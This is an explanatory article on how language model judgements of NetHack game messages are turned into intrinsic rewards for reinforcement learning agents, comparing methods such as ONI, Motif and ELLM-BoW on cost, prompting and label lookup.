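# Turning language model judgements into intrinsic rewards for reinforcement learning agents

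## Why a language model's judgement has to be converted into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. When the task rarely gives a reward, the agent has little to learn from, so researchers often add a second reward for signs of progress. In recent years, several groups have used large language models to produce this second reward. A model trained on much text about a game can often judge from a one-line description whether something good has just happened. But each judgement is a piece of text about one event and takes time to produce, while the learning algorithm needs a number at every step of a training run that may last for billions of steps. Several methods now convert these judgements into rewards, and they differ mainly in the reward they give for events the language model has never judged.

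### Agents, returns and sparse rewards

At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as the contents of a game screen, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a new observation and a reward. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, written $\pi$, usually a neural network that takes in observations and puts out a probability for each possible action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

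$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. The same reward 1,000 steps away adds about 0.00004.

In each round of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, the current policy acts for a while. PPO then estimates whether the return after each action was higher or lower than expected at that point, and makes the actions that did better more likely. "Proximal" refers to a limit on these changes. Once an action's probability has changed by a set fraction, often 10 or 20 per cent, moving it further in the same direction in that round does not improve PPO's training objective.

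PPO learns from differences between returns. If a batch of experience contains no reward, every action has a return of zero and PPO has nothing to reinforce. This usually happens when the extrinsic reward, which the environment gives for the task itself, is sparse. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) notes that a reward of 1 for solving the task and 0 otherwise is easy to write down and represents the goal accurately, but gives the optimiser a zero gradient almost everywhere.

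The problem occurs even in small worlds. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on a small grid where they had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. Agents rewarded only for finishing succeeded in 2.3% of the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes. Agents trained by the same algorithm with hand-designed and hand-tuned bonuses succeeded in all of the last 100.

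Bonuses of this sort are intrinsic rewards: additional rewards, not given by the environment, that are meant to guide or speed up learning. The agent trains on the two together,

$$\bar{r}(o_t) = r(o_t) + \beta \cdot r^{\text{int}}(o_t),$$

where $r$ is the extrinsic reward, $r^{\text{int}}$ the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ a weight that the designer picks. PPO treats the sum as it would treat any other reward. It has no way of knowing that one part defines the task and the other part is only a hint, so an error in the hint pulls on the policy just as a real reward would.

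### Novelty bonuses and NetHack

Hand-written bonuses require someone who knows the task, and they have to be rewritten for each new task. A novelty bonus is a general-purpose substitute that rewards the agent for observations unlike those it has met before. Random network distillation (RND), a common version, trains one neural network to predict the output of another, whose random weights never change, on the observations the agent meets. The agent receives the prediction error as its intrinsic reward, and this error is small on familiar observations and large on unfamiliar ones. In a maze of modest size, the bonus fades in rooms the agent has already visited, so the unvisited rooms offer the largest rewards.

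That logic is weaker in much larger worlds. The standard example is NetHack, a text-based dungeon game first released in 1987, in which the player steers a hero down more than 50 levels to fetch an amulet and then carries it back out. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) packaged the game for reinforcement learning research. NetHack has over 450 items and 580 monster types, it generates new levels for every episode, and a winning run can easily take hundreds of thousands of turns. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, lists sparse reward and the game's extreme length among the reasons agents that learn NetHack from scratch do badly.

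Küttler and colleagues argued that novelty bonuses are probably not enough in such a game, because the agent finds itself in new situations all the time. A bonus that is available nearly everywhere gives the agent little guidance about where to go. It also ignores whether the new thing is useful, since starving for the first time is as novel as finding a staircase for the first time.

The evidence is more mixed on easy tasks than the argument suggests. In the same team's experiments, RND raised agents' success rate at finding the staircase out of the first level by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the four characters tested, and lowered it by 13 points for the fourth. The results were clearer on deeper tasks. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) gave agents an extrinsic reward only for reaching the third or fourth dungeon level. Agents trained on that reward alone never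 succeeded, and neither did agents with RND added.

These agents lack background knowledge. Klissarov and colleagues point out that when an agent first picks up a key, nothing in its experience connects keys with locked doors, whereas a person knows at once that a key is worth having. Language models have learned a good deal of this common sense from text, including text about NetHack, which has a large wiki and many published guides. They are also easy to consult about the game, because it prints short messages at the top of the screen about what has just happened, such as the hero killing a monster, finding some gold or bumping into a wall. These messages serve as captions, which are short texts that describe an observation. A language model acting as an annotator can label a caption 1 for helpful or 0 for unhelpful, without the map or any information about the agent's controls. However,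 a message appears on only about 10 to 20% of game screens, and the caption is blank on the rest.

### The cost of asking at every step

The simplest method, sending each caption to the annotator as it appears and using the label as the reward, is too slow. Zheng and colleagues built ONI, a system in which a language model judges the agent's observations during training. Their training machine ran 480 copies of NetHack at once and completed 2 billion steps in 19 to 20 hours, or roughly 28,000 steps per second. The annotator, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, ran on a separate machine with a single A100 graphics processor. In the same period it labelled about 810,000 captions, or 11 to 12 per second, enough to cover 0.04% of the steps.

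At that annotation rate, labelling every step of one training run would take:

- 810,000 captions ÷ 19.5 hours ≈ 41,500 captions per hour
- 2,000,000,000 steps ÷ 41,500 per hour ≈ 48,200 hours
- 48,200 hours ≈ 2,008 days ≈ 5.5 years

If throughput grew in proportion to the number of processors, the annotator would need about 2,500 of them instead of one to keep pace with the game. That is a lot of equipment for a single run, and a larger and better-informed annotator would need even more.

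The figure of five and a half years is also somewhat too high, because it includes steps with blank screens, which don't need a new judgement. But sending only the 10 to 20% of steps that carry a message would still take between 200 and 400 days, and sending every fourth step, blank or not, would take about 16 months. Storing the judgement of each message and reusing it whenever the message recurs would save far more time than either. However, the annotator would then no longer judge each observation, and reusing stored judgements is already one of the ways of converting them into rewards.

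Even a much lighter text model slows training when it runs inside the training loop. Zheng and colleagues also tried a reward based on sentence embeddings, in which a small network turns each caption into a vector for comparison with a written goal. On an older processor, the speed fell from 28,000 to 1,400 steps per second, even with the vectors stored for reuse. Recomputing them each time made training about 100 times slower than before.

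Earlier work used a language model directly as the reward function, and this succeeded because the tasks were small. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to judge whether an agent's behaviour met an objective that a user had described in words or through a few examples. A short piece of code turned the answer into 0 or 1. Training lasted 10,000 steps in the Ultimatum Game, where the agent accepts or rejects a single proposed division of money, and 500 steps in two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The longest task was a negotiation over books, hats and balls that ran to at most 100 time steps. The agents' accuracy in that task was on average within 4% of that of agents trained on the true reward.

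Kwon and colleagues' method needed fewer than one call per observation, although Zheng and colleagues class it among the methods that need a call for every observation. In the negotiation task, GPT-3 judged a whole episode at once, so one call covered every step. For the two simpler tasks, Kwon and colleagues had limited resources for querying GPT-3, so they collected its answers in batches and saved them for use as rewards. The limit on queries was already affecting the method's design at a few thousand steps.

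Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models*, came closer to judging individual steps. They trained agents to control a simulated robot arm that pushed buttons or lifted an umbrella out of a stand. A 13-billion-parameter language model received a description of the arm's latest movement and output "good move" or "bad move". A program searched the output for those words and gave a reward of +1 for "good move", −1 for "bad move", or 0 if it found neither. After training, the agents succeeded in 70.3% of button episodes and 68.7% of umbrella episodes, compared with 41.6% and 26.1% for agents without the feedback. These gains are large, but they come from only three training runs per condition on two tasks.

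Here a single rule converts the judgement into a number, and nothing more elaborate was needed. Training lasted at most 200,000 steps, and the agent queried the language model every fourth step (not every step, as Zheng and colleagues say), for a maximum of 50,000 queries. ONI's annotator could answer that many in an hour and a quarter. A NetHack run has 10,000 times as many steps.

### Letting the model write the reward function

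Another way to avoid the heavy computation is to consult the language model before training and have it write a program that computes the reward. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between using a language model as an implicit reward model, which supplies the reward values itself, and having it produce an explicit reward model as executable code. The code needs very little computation at each step, and researchers have had good results with this approach on simulated robots, where the reward is typically a formula over positions, distances and speeds.

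Having a language model write the reward as code suits a game like NetHack less well. The model has to see the environment's source code, or at least a careful description of the variables that the reward function will receive. The reward also has to be simple enough for a short program to express. A short program can increase the reward as a gripper nears a button, but it probably can't tell good news from bad across the many thousands of messages that a dungeon game can print. An annotator that reads the messages doesn't need such a program. Even where code suits the task, it isn't reliable on a first attempt. In the key-and-door grid, one program that Wang and colleagues examined gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles to collect it and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

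Rewards derived from a language model's judgements therefore remain attractive for text-rich environments, if a few hundred thousand judgements can provide rewards for two billion steps.

### A six-step episode

The invented episode below illustrates the difficulty. Its wording follows real NetHack messages, but the episode is much denser than real play, where most of the screens would be blank. The extrinsic reward is 0 at all six steps. The annotator has so far labelled only two captions, the ones about the newt (a weak early monster) and the door.

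| Step | Caption | Label so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You kill the newt!" | 1 (helpful) |
| 2 | "You kill the jackal!" | none |
| 3 | "That door is closed." | 0 (unhelpful) |
| 4 | "You kill the newt!" | 1 (helpful) |
| 5 | "You find a hidden passage." | none |
| 6 | (blank) | none |

Two labels cover three of the six steps, because the newt message appears twice. A NetHack player could easily judge the other three. Killing a jackal is much like killing a newt, and a hidden passage may be worth more than either, since it can open up the rest of the level. The blank screen means nothing worth reporting has happened. The annotator might well judge them the same way, but it has not yet seen these captions, and PPO still needs a number at steps 2, 5 and 6.

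## What the language model is asked, and about which observations

Three of the captions in the six-step episode still have no label. The label each should get depends on how the annotator interprets "helpful". The annotator is far slower than the game, so it may not receive every caption, and any it doesn't receive will stay unlabelled.

### Progress and information

A caption can be helpful because it shows progress towards winning or because it contains useful information. "That door is closed." is informative because there may be a room behind the door, but the agent is no closer to winning than before. A caption reporting the agent's tenth newt kill contains nothing new for the player, but the kill still adds slightly to the agent's experience points.

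Zheng and colleagues chose progress as the criterion for ONI. Under their prompt, a message counts as "helpful" only if it helps the agent solve the game, regardless of whether it is "informative to the player to make decisions". This is a sensible choice for a reward, because an agent rewarded for every informative message could probably keep earning reward by inspecting its surroundings without making progress in the game.

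The prompt isn't entirely consistent on this point. Zheng and colleagues class one of its worked examples, "You hear someone counting money.", as extremely helpful because the sound suggests gold nearby, even though the agent has gained only information at that moment.

Motif's rewards have the same mixture. Klissarov and colleagues found "The door opens." among the messages with the highest reward. They call such rewards anticipatory, because the annotator prefers the event for what usually follows it. This is arguably an advantage, since the agent gets credit for opening the door before it finds whatever lies behind it. In practice, "helpful for progress" includes information that tends to lead to progress.

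Other intrinsic rewards aim at new observations as such. A recent example is *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026), where the agent is itself a small language model that acts over many turns in text environments. In one of these, ALFWorld, it does household chores such as finding a knife, cleaning it and putting it away. The agent's memory $s_t$ is the set of distinct observations it has had so far in the episode, and the intrinsic reward is

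$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \begin{cases} -p & \text{if } o_{t+1} \in s_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is a fixed penalty, one fortieth of the reward for success. A program checks for an exact match between texts, so no language model judges anything. "Informative" has a narrow meaning here: the agent has not yet seen this observation in this episode. If an episode has $L$ observations and $n$ of them are distinct, the penalties add up to $-p(L-n)$. For a given length, the agent loses least by seeing as many different things as it can.

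The rule suits ALFWorld, where the feedback comes from a fixed set of templates and a repeated observation often means a wasted step. Dupty and colleagues trained two agents that differed only in the penalty. After 100 training steps, 37.0% of the penalised agent's steps repeated an earlier observation, compared with 59.3% for the other agent. The penalised agent also found the object it needed more often, in 87.5% of episodes compared with 76.6%. The gap was wider in household scenes that neither agent had seen during training (85.9% compared with 64.8%). These results come from a single pair of training runs, but the difference is large.

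The same rule would give odd results in NetHack. The table shows its results for the captions of the six-step episode, next to the labels that an annotator judging progress gave or would probably give.

| Step | Caption | Label for progress | Penalty for a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You kill the newt!" | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | "You kill the jackal!" | probably 1 | 0 |
| 3 | "That door is closed." | 0 | 0 |
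| 4 | "You kill the newt!" | 1 | $-p$ |
| 5 | "You find a hidden passage." | probably 1 | 0 |
| 6 | (blank) | probably 0 | 0 |

The agent receives a penalty only at the step with the second newt, even though that step is a real, if small, success. Most NetHack screens have no message, so a rule based only on captions would penalise the agent at most steps, whatever it did.

### A label, a preference or a similarity

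A designer who has chosen to ask about progress must still decide how to phrase the question. ONI's lookup and classification variants ask for a label for one caption at a time, which requires a threshold for helpfulness. Zheng and colleagues assign 1 to "extremely helpful" messages and 0 to unhelpful, neutral and lukewarm ones, but their examples count five gold pieces as extremely helpful, so the threshold is lower than the wording suggests. The labels therefore don't distinguish a blank screen from a disaster, or a few coins from a rare artifact.

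Motif and ONI's ranking variant show the annotator two captions and ask which one is better. The annotator answers with a preference from the set $\{1, 2, \varnothing\}$, where $\varnothing$ means neither. It no longer needs an absolute standard, and its answers can in principle rank a rare artifact above a few coins. But each call covers two captions and yields only their order, so ONI's ranking variant completes fewer annotations than ONI's other two variants in the same time. Turning these preferences into a reward also requires fitting a model.

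Klissarov and colleagues allow the annotator to abstain because forcing a choice between equally dull captions would add noise, and because abstentions help normalise the reward. In one of their examples, the annotator compared a blank caption with "It's solid stone.", the message for walking into a wall, and abstained. The two captions are identical in roughly 5 to 10% of sampled pairs, often because both are blank. For these pairs, the program records $\varnothing$ without consulting the annotator.

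Embedding similarity dispenses with judgement. In ELLM, a method that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model suggests goals for the agent. The reward then depends on how close the caption of the current observation is to a goal when an encoder turns both into vectors. Since ELLM needs a language model call for every observation, Zheng and colleagues built a cheaper version for NetHack, ELLM-BoW, with a fixed goal text $g$. "BoW" stands for bag of words: the vector for a text is simply the sum of ready-made vectors for its words,

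$$e(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i, \qquad \text{similarity}(c, g) = \frac{e(c) \cdot e(g)}{\lVert e(c) \rVert \, \lVert e(g) \rVert},$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the vectors for the $m$ words of caption $c$. ELLM-BoW pays this similarity, with a repeat discount, as the intrinsic reward. Without the discount its success rate was zero on all three tasks in that test. With it, the method did about as well as Motif and ONI on the standard NetHack tasks, which is surprising for a reward that involves no language model at all.

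A sum of word vectors can't capture word order. The goals "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold" contain the same seven words, so they have the same vector, and every caption in the game gets the same reward under both. The word "not" adds its own vector but doesn't reverse the contribution of the words after it.

A better encoder accounts for word order, but that may not be enough. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward based on similarity to a task description, measured with a pretrained text encoder. Agents trained on this reward reached the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, in 3% of episodes. With a Motif reward, learned from a language model's preferences, agents reached them in 9%. Agents made no progress with either reward on three longer tasks that combined several goals.

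### The two prompts

Both systems open with the same general instruction, which casts the annotator as a helpful and honest judge of good play and progress in NetHack. ONI's prompt for single captions then asks for three things in a fixed order:

1. a statement of what the annotator knows about NetHack, including the goal of the game
2. a one-sentence analysis of the message
3. the label, written as FOO for extremely helpful or BAR for everything else.

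A language model produces text from left to right, so the label comes last, where it can be based on the knowledge and analysis before it. This order makes the answers longer, and the annotator restates its knowledge of the game for every caption, even though that knowledge doesn't depend on the caption.

The prompt also includes an instruction to favour play that leads to a high score, for instance through killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. Of its four worked examples, three are labelled FOO: killing a goblin and reaching experience level 4, the sound of money being counted, and five gold pieces. The fourth, "That door is closed.", is labelled BAR. The two labels in the six-step episode come almost directly from the prompt, since a newt is a monster like the goblin, only weaker, and the door message is itself one of the examples.

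Motif's prompt, which ONI's ranking variant reuses, has no worked examples. It presents two messages and instructs the language model to describe what it knows about NetHack, analyse each message, compare them "based on first principles", and then choose the first, the second or none. A program searches the response for this choice. If it can't find one, it prompts the model once more, and drops the pair if that also fails. The overall response rate was around 90% for most versions of the prompt.

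The written analyses let a reader check the annotator's reasons as well as its verdicts, and the reasons are sometimes worse than the verdicts. In another of Klissarov and colleagues' examples, one message mentions a staircase up and an orcish helm, and the other is "It's solid stone." The annotator chose the first, which seems right, but its stated reason was that a staircase up suggests a way deeper into the dungeon, when such a staircase leads the other way.

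The sentence about what kind of play to favour is optional in Motif. When Klissarov and colleagues left it out, the annotator had to infer what counts as good play in NetHack. Agents trained only on the resulting intrinsic reward still achieved good game scores, but including the sentence improved the scores considerably.

### Changing the goal

The goal is a sentence in the prompt, so a designer can change it and retrain the agent. Zheng and colleagues varied the goal to compare the language model's judgement with word similarity. They trained agents without extrinsic reward under two opposite goals, one to collect gold without killing monsters and the other to kill monsters without collecting gold.

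The two ELLM-BoW agents collected almost the same amount of gold and killed almost the same number of monsters. Their full goal texts were longer than the seven-word versions above and did not contain exactly the same words, but both mentioned gold, combat, killing monsters and the dungeon, so their vectors were presumably close. By contrast, each agent trained on ONI's labels did more of the activity its goal favoured.

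(One sub-caption names ONI-classification as the variant in this test. That is almost certainly a slip. In the journal version, *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2025), the plot legends read ONI-retrieval, the variant that looks up stored labels. The text, the main caption and the appendix agree with the legends.)

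When Zheng and colleagues changed ONI's goal, they also changed the labels of the worked examples in its prompt. The examples with five gold pieces and counted money became BAR under the combat goal, and the dead goblin example became BAR under the gold goal. The prompt therefore gave the annotator the right labels for typical kills and gold finds, while ELLM-BoW had only the goal text. The test shows that ONI's whole prompt can steer an agent, but not how much the annotator could infer from the goal sentence alone. The plots also suggest that steering didn't produce a better gold collector. Their gold axes run to about 15 for ELLM-BoW and about 8 for ONI, so the ONI agent trained for gold probably collected less of it than either ELLM-BoW agent, even though ELLM-BoW didn't distinguish between the goals.

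Klissarov and colleagues had earlier steered Motif in a similar way, using three versions of the optional sentence and no worked examples. They compared each agent with one trained using the prompt without that sentence, on the measure that matched the agent's goal.

| Goal in the prompt | Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise gold | gold collected | +106% | 64% to 157% |
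| Go down the dungeon | descents | +17% | 9% to 26% |
| Engage in combat | monsters killed | +150% | 140% to 161% |

These effects come from changing a sentence or two, and all three are clearly above zero. The small figure for descents may be partly due to the baseline, because an annotator with no stated goal already favours exploration and going deeper.

Each sentence also contained a prohibition. For example, the gold collector's annotator was told never to prefer agents that fought or went down the dungeon. The table doesn't measure whether the agents respected these prohibitions. The opposite-goals test is better evidence on that question because it counted both gold and kills for every agent.

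The messages whose rank rose most under each prompt show what the agents were pursuing. The combat agent's goal was to engage in combat, so its messages included "You miss the newt." and "The jackal bites!" as well as "You hit the newt." The gold agent's included several small finds of gold and the question "In what direction?", which the annotator seems to have associated with opening doors and so with what might be behind them. Wording can also have unintended effects. In one task, a prompt with nearly the same meaning led to completely different behaviour.

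### How good the annotator has to be

A language model needs information about NetHack to judge the game's messages. When Klissarov and colleagues asked FLAN-T5 XXL, an older model, about NetHack, it described a first-person shooter. Llama 2 70B gave a detailed and largely accurate description, and it became Motif's annotator.

Agents reached the third dungeon level more often when their reward was based on a larger Llama 2 annotator, with success rising from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. In a second task, finding a character called the Oracle, agents succeeded much more consistently with the 70-billion model than with the two smaller ones.

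Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1, a later generation, and found no significant difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions on the Oracle task or on game score. They concluded that the small model was sufficient and used it for ONI. The most likely explanation is that judging short messages from the early game is simple enough that even the small Llama 3.1 model does it as well as it can be done. But there were only five runs per condition, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. The comparison also used Motif's preferences, and a model that can choose between two messages may be less reliable when it labels one message alone.

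*MaestroMotif*'s agents learn five separate skills: descending, ascending, exploring, trading with shopkeepers and using altars. Each skill has its own reward, derived from an annotator's preferences. Messages alone had been enough for a reward that favoured generally good play, but in initial experiments Klissarov and colleagues found that they gave too little context for rewards specific to a skill. For example, "You kill the newt!" indicates progress for almost any NetHack player, but it doesn't show whether the hero is descending or ascending.

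They therefore added two of the player's statistics, the dungeon level and the experience level. They also gave the annotator the difference between the current state and the state 100 steps earlier. If the dungeon level has risen by one, the agent has gone down, which counts in favour of the descending skill and against the ascending one. The difference is a very short history, so the annotator doesn't have to read the hundred observations in between. Because the reward now depends on more than the current screen, the program that computes it has to keep the earlier states.

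### Motif's ready-made dataset

The annotator can judge only the observations it is sent, and Motif collects these before training its own agent. Klissarov and colleagues trained a standard NetHack agent to maximise the game score for a billion steps, recording 100 episodes every 100 million steps. Doing this with ten different random seeds produced about 10 million observations, from which they drew 500,000 pairs for the annotator. Because the recordings come from early and late in training, they include both clumsy and competent play.

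Zheng and colleagues object that this presupposes what intrinsic rewards are meant to supply. The game score is a dense reward, and agents can learn from it without help. In a task with a sparse reward there is normally nothing comparable to train the data-collecting agent on, and an agent that learns nothing will mostly record observations from the first few rooms. They also count the billion extra steps against Motif. (With ten seeds, the original collection must have taken about ten billion steps, five times as many as one of ONI's training runs.)

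The objection is strong for Motif's NetHack experiments, but the observations don't have to come from a score-trained agent. Motif's annotator needs only observations, without actions or rewards, and Klissarov and colleagues point out that these are often easy to obtain, such as from videos of people playing. *MaestroMotif* added recordings of human games.

The dataset doesn't have to contain very good play either. Klissarov and colleagues discarded every pair with an observation from an episode that scored above a certain limit. Lowering the limit to 700 points, which left around 100,000 pairs, reduced Motif's performance only slightly. At a limit of 400, performance collapsed, but only a few tens of thousands of pairs remained, so the cause could be worse play, less data or both. Zheng and colleagues' objection still applies to a new task with no score, recordings or players.

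### Judging observations during training

ONI has the annotator judge what the agent is meeting now, which removes the need for a dataset. The difficulty is to do this without making the game wait. The system builds on Sample Factory, a program for fast reinforcement learning that splits the work among separate processes, and adds an annotation process and a language model server on a second machine. For single captions, the data flow as follows:

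1. Rollout workers run the 480 copies of NetHack and save the observations. Policy workers choose the actions, in batches.
2. The main learning process collects the new experience. Captions that have no label yet go into a queue.
3. The annotation process takes captions from the queue, inserts each into the prompt and sends it over the network to the server.
4. The server returns the annotator's answers, and the annotation process passes the labels back.
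5. A second thread of the learning process stores each caption with its label in a table.
6. The main thread computes intrinsic rewards from the table, or from a reward model that it trains on the table, and updates the policy with PPO.

These steps are asynchronous, meaning they all run at the same time and none waits for another. If the annotator is slow, the agent keeps training with the labels that exist so far. The annotator receives captions in batches of 100 and labels 11 or 12 per second, so a batch takes about nine seconds. In that time, each copy of the game advances about 500 steps, so a new label mostly helps when the caption appears again later.

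A reward model trained on the first few hundred labels could easily overfit, memorising them and learning nothing general. Until 25,000 labels have arrived, ONI therefore updates the model only a few times whenever new ones come in. After that, it updates the model continuously.

The queue is last-in-first-out, so the annotator always deals with the newest caption first. Suppose the three unlabelled captions of the six-step episode enter an empty queue in the order in which they occurred. The annotator then takes the blank caption first, the hidden passage second and the jackal last. If new captions keep arriving in the meantime, the jackal may wait a long time. It goes back on top of the queue when another jackal dies, since an unlabelled caption enters the queue each time the agent meets it. The rule thus favours common captions and recent ones, which are also the captions that the current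 policy will probably meet next. A rare but important message from early in training can sink to the bottom and stay there. Zheng and colleagues chose the rule for its simplicity and mention selection by the reward model's uncertainty as an alternative. (The ranking variant has to choose pairs, and does so differently.)

Annotation and reward model training slow the system modestly. Sample Factory alone ran at about 32,000 steps per second on the test machine. It ran at 30,000 with annotation but no reward model, and at 26,000 with a classifier training at the same time. Over two billion steps, which take about 17 hours with Sample Factory alone, annotation adds roughly one hour, or four when the classifier is also training. Most of the slowdown comes from training the reward model, because annotation runs elsewhere.

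The annotator sees few of the observations. When Zheng and colleagues used four graphics processors on the annotation server instead of one, the number of annotations roughly doubled, but the agents did no better on game score or the Oracle task with any of the three variants.

Zheng and colleagues suspect that many labels are redundant, which fits the way the queue works. The captions an agent meets constantly in the first levels of the dungeon get their labels early, so extra capacity goes to captions that may never appear again. More hardware might still help in a task where important messages are rare and varied, but which captions the annotator sees first would probably matter more there.

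## Looking up stored labels

ONI's labels pile up in a table while the agent trains. The simplest way to turn them into a reward is to look up each new caption in this table and pay the label stored there. A caption that isn't in the table earns nothing. Zheng and colleagues use the rule

$$r^{\text{int}}(o_t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the table has no entry for } c_t \\ \mathcal{H}(c_t) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

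where $c_t$ is the caption of observation $o_t$, $\mathcal{H}$ is the table, and $\mathcal{H}(c)$ is the label, 0 or 1, stored for caption $c$. The table is a hash table, which computes an entry's storage position from the text itself. Finding an entry therefore takes about as long among a million captions as among a hundred.

### From first sight to first payment

The jackal caption from the six-step episode would pass through the system as follows:

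1. A jackal dies in one of the 480 copies of the game. The training thread looks up "You kill the jackal!", finds no entry, pays 0 and puts the caption in the queue.
2. When the caption's turn comes, the annotator labels it 1.
3. The feedback thread adds the caption and its label to the table.
4. Another jackal dies, in any of the 480 copies. The lookup now succeeds and pays 1.

The agent never receives a reward for the first kill, because ONI makes a single training pass over each batch of experience and a label that arrives later can't change what the agent learned from that batch. This loss is negligible for a common caption. But a caption that occurs only once in the whole run never produces a reward, even if the annotator labels it correctly within seconds.

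### The six-step episode under lookup

The last column below assumes that the annotator would judge the unlabelled captions as a NetHack player would.

| Step | Caption | In the table? | Lookup reward | Reward with every caption labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You kill the newt!" | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | "You kill the jackal!" | no | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "That door is closed." | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | "You kill the newt!" | yes | 1 | 1 |
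| 5 | "You find a hidden passage." | no | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | (blank) | no | 0 | 0 |

Lookup gives rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, before a repeat discount that would reduce the reward for the second newt. The jackal and the passage get 0 because they have no labels, while the blank screen's 0 happens to be correct.

The closed door is labelled 0 and the hidden passage is missing from the table, but PPO receives the same reward of 0 for both. Once the agent earns a reward of 1 for newts, time spent searching for passages brings in less reward than expected. The agent may then learn to search less, although the passage could be the most useful event in the episode. This is a false negative reward, meaning that the agent gets no reward for an observation that does help.

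One argument for a default reward of zero is that a missing label can't then give the agent a reward it doesn't deserve. If the default were 0.5, for example, the agent would receive a reward for every message the annotator hadn't labelled yet. This would act as a novelty bonus, favouring odd messages over useful ones.

### How much of the game a table can cover

A table's coverage depends on how often its captions appear. If $p(c)$ is the share of steps at which caption $c$ appears under the current policy, then

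$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{H}} p(c).$$

In the six-step episode, the table holds two of the five distinct captions but covers half of the steps. In real play, one entry for the blank caption would cover 80 to 90% of all steps, so coverage is more informative when measured only on screens with a message.

Labelling 0.04% of observations can be enough because captions repeat. In one test of ONI's ranking variant, the number of distinct captions levelled off at about 70,000. At 41,500 captions per hour, the annotator could label all of these in about 1.7 hours. However, the agents in that test failed to learn, and an agent that gets deeper into the dungeon probably meets many more messages. ONI's 810,000 annotations per run also suggest this, since the system is meant to label each caption only once.

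With so much repetition, a system could also stop and wait whenever a label is missing. Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a small key-and-door grid. At each step, their program builds a prompt from the goal and the objects in view, asking for a rating from 0 to 10 of how much the new state helps. It calls the language model only if it can't find the same prompt in its store. Every state therefore gets a real rating, and the agent waits while the model produces it. (In their pseudocode the store starts empty in each episode, so the model has to answer the same prompts again. Keeping the store would presumably have saved most of the calls.)

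In NetHack, waiting for 70,000 labels would add 1.7 hours to a run of 19 to 20 hours, and waiting for 810,000 would double the length of the run. The actual delays would be longer, because captions would reach the annotator a few at a time instead of in batches of 100. Zheng and colleagues considered pausing the game during labelling, but thought it more realistic to let it continue.

### What exact matching saves and costs

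Lookup has no reward model to train and no threshold to tune, and each label can affect the reward as soon as it enters the table. Zheng and colleagues call the reward "hyperparameter-free". The table itself has no settings to choose, but the designer still has to set the weight $\beta$ and the strength of the repeat discount.

A stored label applies only to an identical caption, so the label for "2 gold pieces." can't be used for "3 gold pieces." Messages that combine two events add to the number of entries needed. The first example in ONI's prompt, "You kill the goblin! Welcome to experience level 4", needs a different entry from the same kill without the level gain. NetHack has several hundred monster types, so plain kill messages could fill several hundred entries, and kills that also bring the hero to a level from 2 to 10 could add nine times as many.

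Most possible messages never come up in the early game, where the same few weak monsters die repeatedly. Zheng and colleagues think lookup did surprisingly well in their experiments because many helpful messages, such as those about kills and hidden passages, recur in the first levels. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results and didn't test it separately.

### A reward that changes during training

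The same event can pay 0 in the first hour of training and 1 in the second. If the label $y_c$ for caption $c$ reaches the table at step $\tau_c$, the caption's reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t(c) = y_c \cdot \mathbb{I}[t \ge \tau_c],$$

where $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each caption's reward therefore changes at most once, from 0 to 1, and never goes back.

The change still alters the return the agent is trained to maximize. PPO's estimate of the expected return comes from earlier rewards, so it is too low for a while after a label of 1 arrives. Suppose the agent typically kills a jackal 50 steps after entering a certain kind of room. With $\gamma = 0.99$, entering the room is now worth $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ more, leaving aside the weight and the repeat discount. Until the estimate adjusts, actions that lead there have higher returns than estimated, and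 PPO reinforces them more strongly than it will later. If the label is right, this pushes the policy in a good direction. But the agent may first have to unlearn something, such as running away from jackals because fighting them reduced its health and brought no reward.

Common captions get their labels early, so the reward soon stops changing in the parts of the game that the agent already knows. When the agent first reaches a new part of the dungeon, many captions there have no label yet and give a reward of 0, so the reward is least complete where the agent has just made progress.

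### Wrong labels stay put, and stay wrong

If the annotator labels the jackal caption 0 by mistake, the agent no longer gets a reward for that caption, but every other entry in the table, including the newt's, stays the same. With a learned model, by contrast, training on one wrong label can shift the output for similar captions too.

An error in one caption's label can still be serious if the caption is common. Wrongly labelling the blank caption 1 would reward the agent on 80 to 90% of screens, and only the repeat discount would keep those rewards from outweighing all others.

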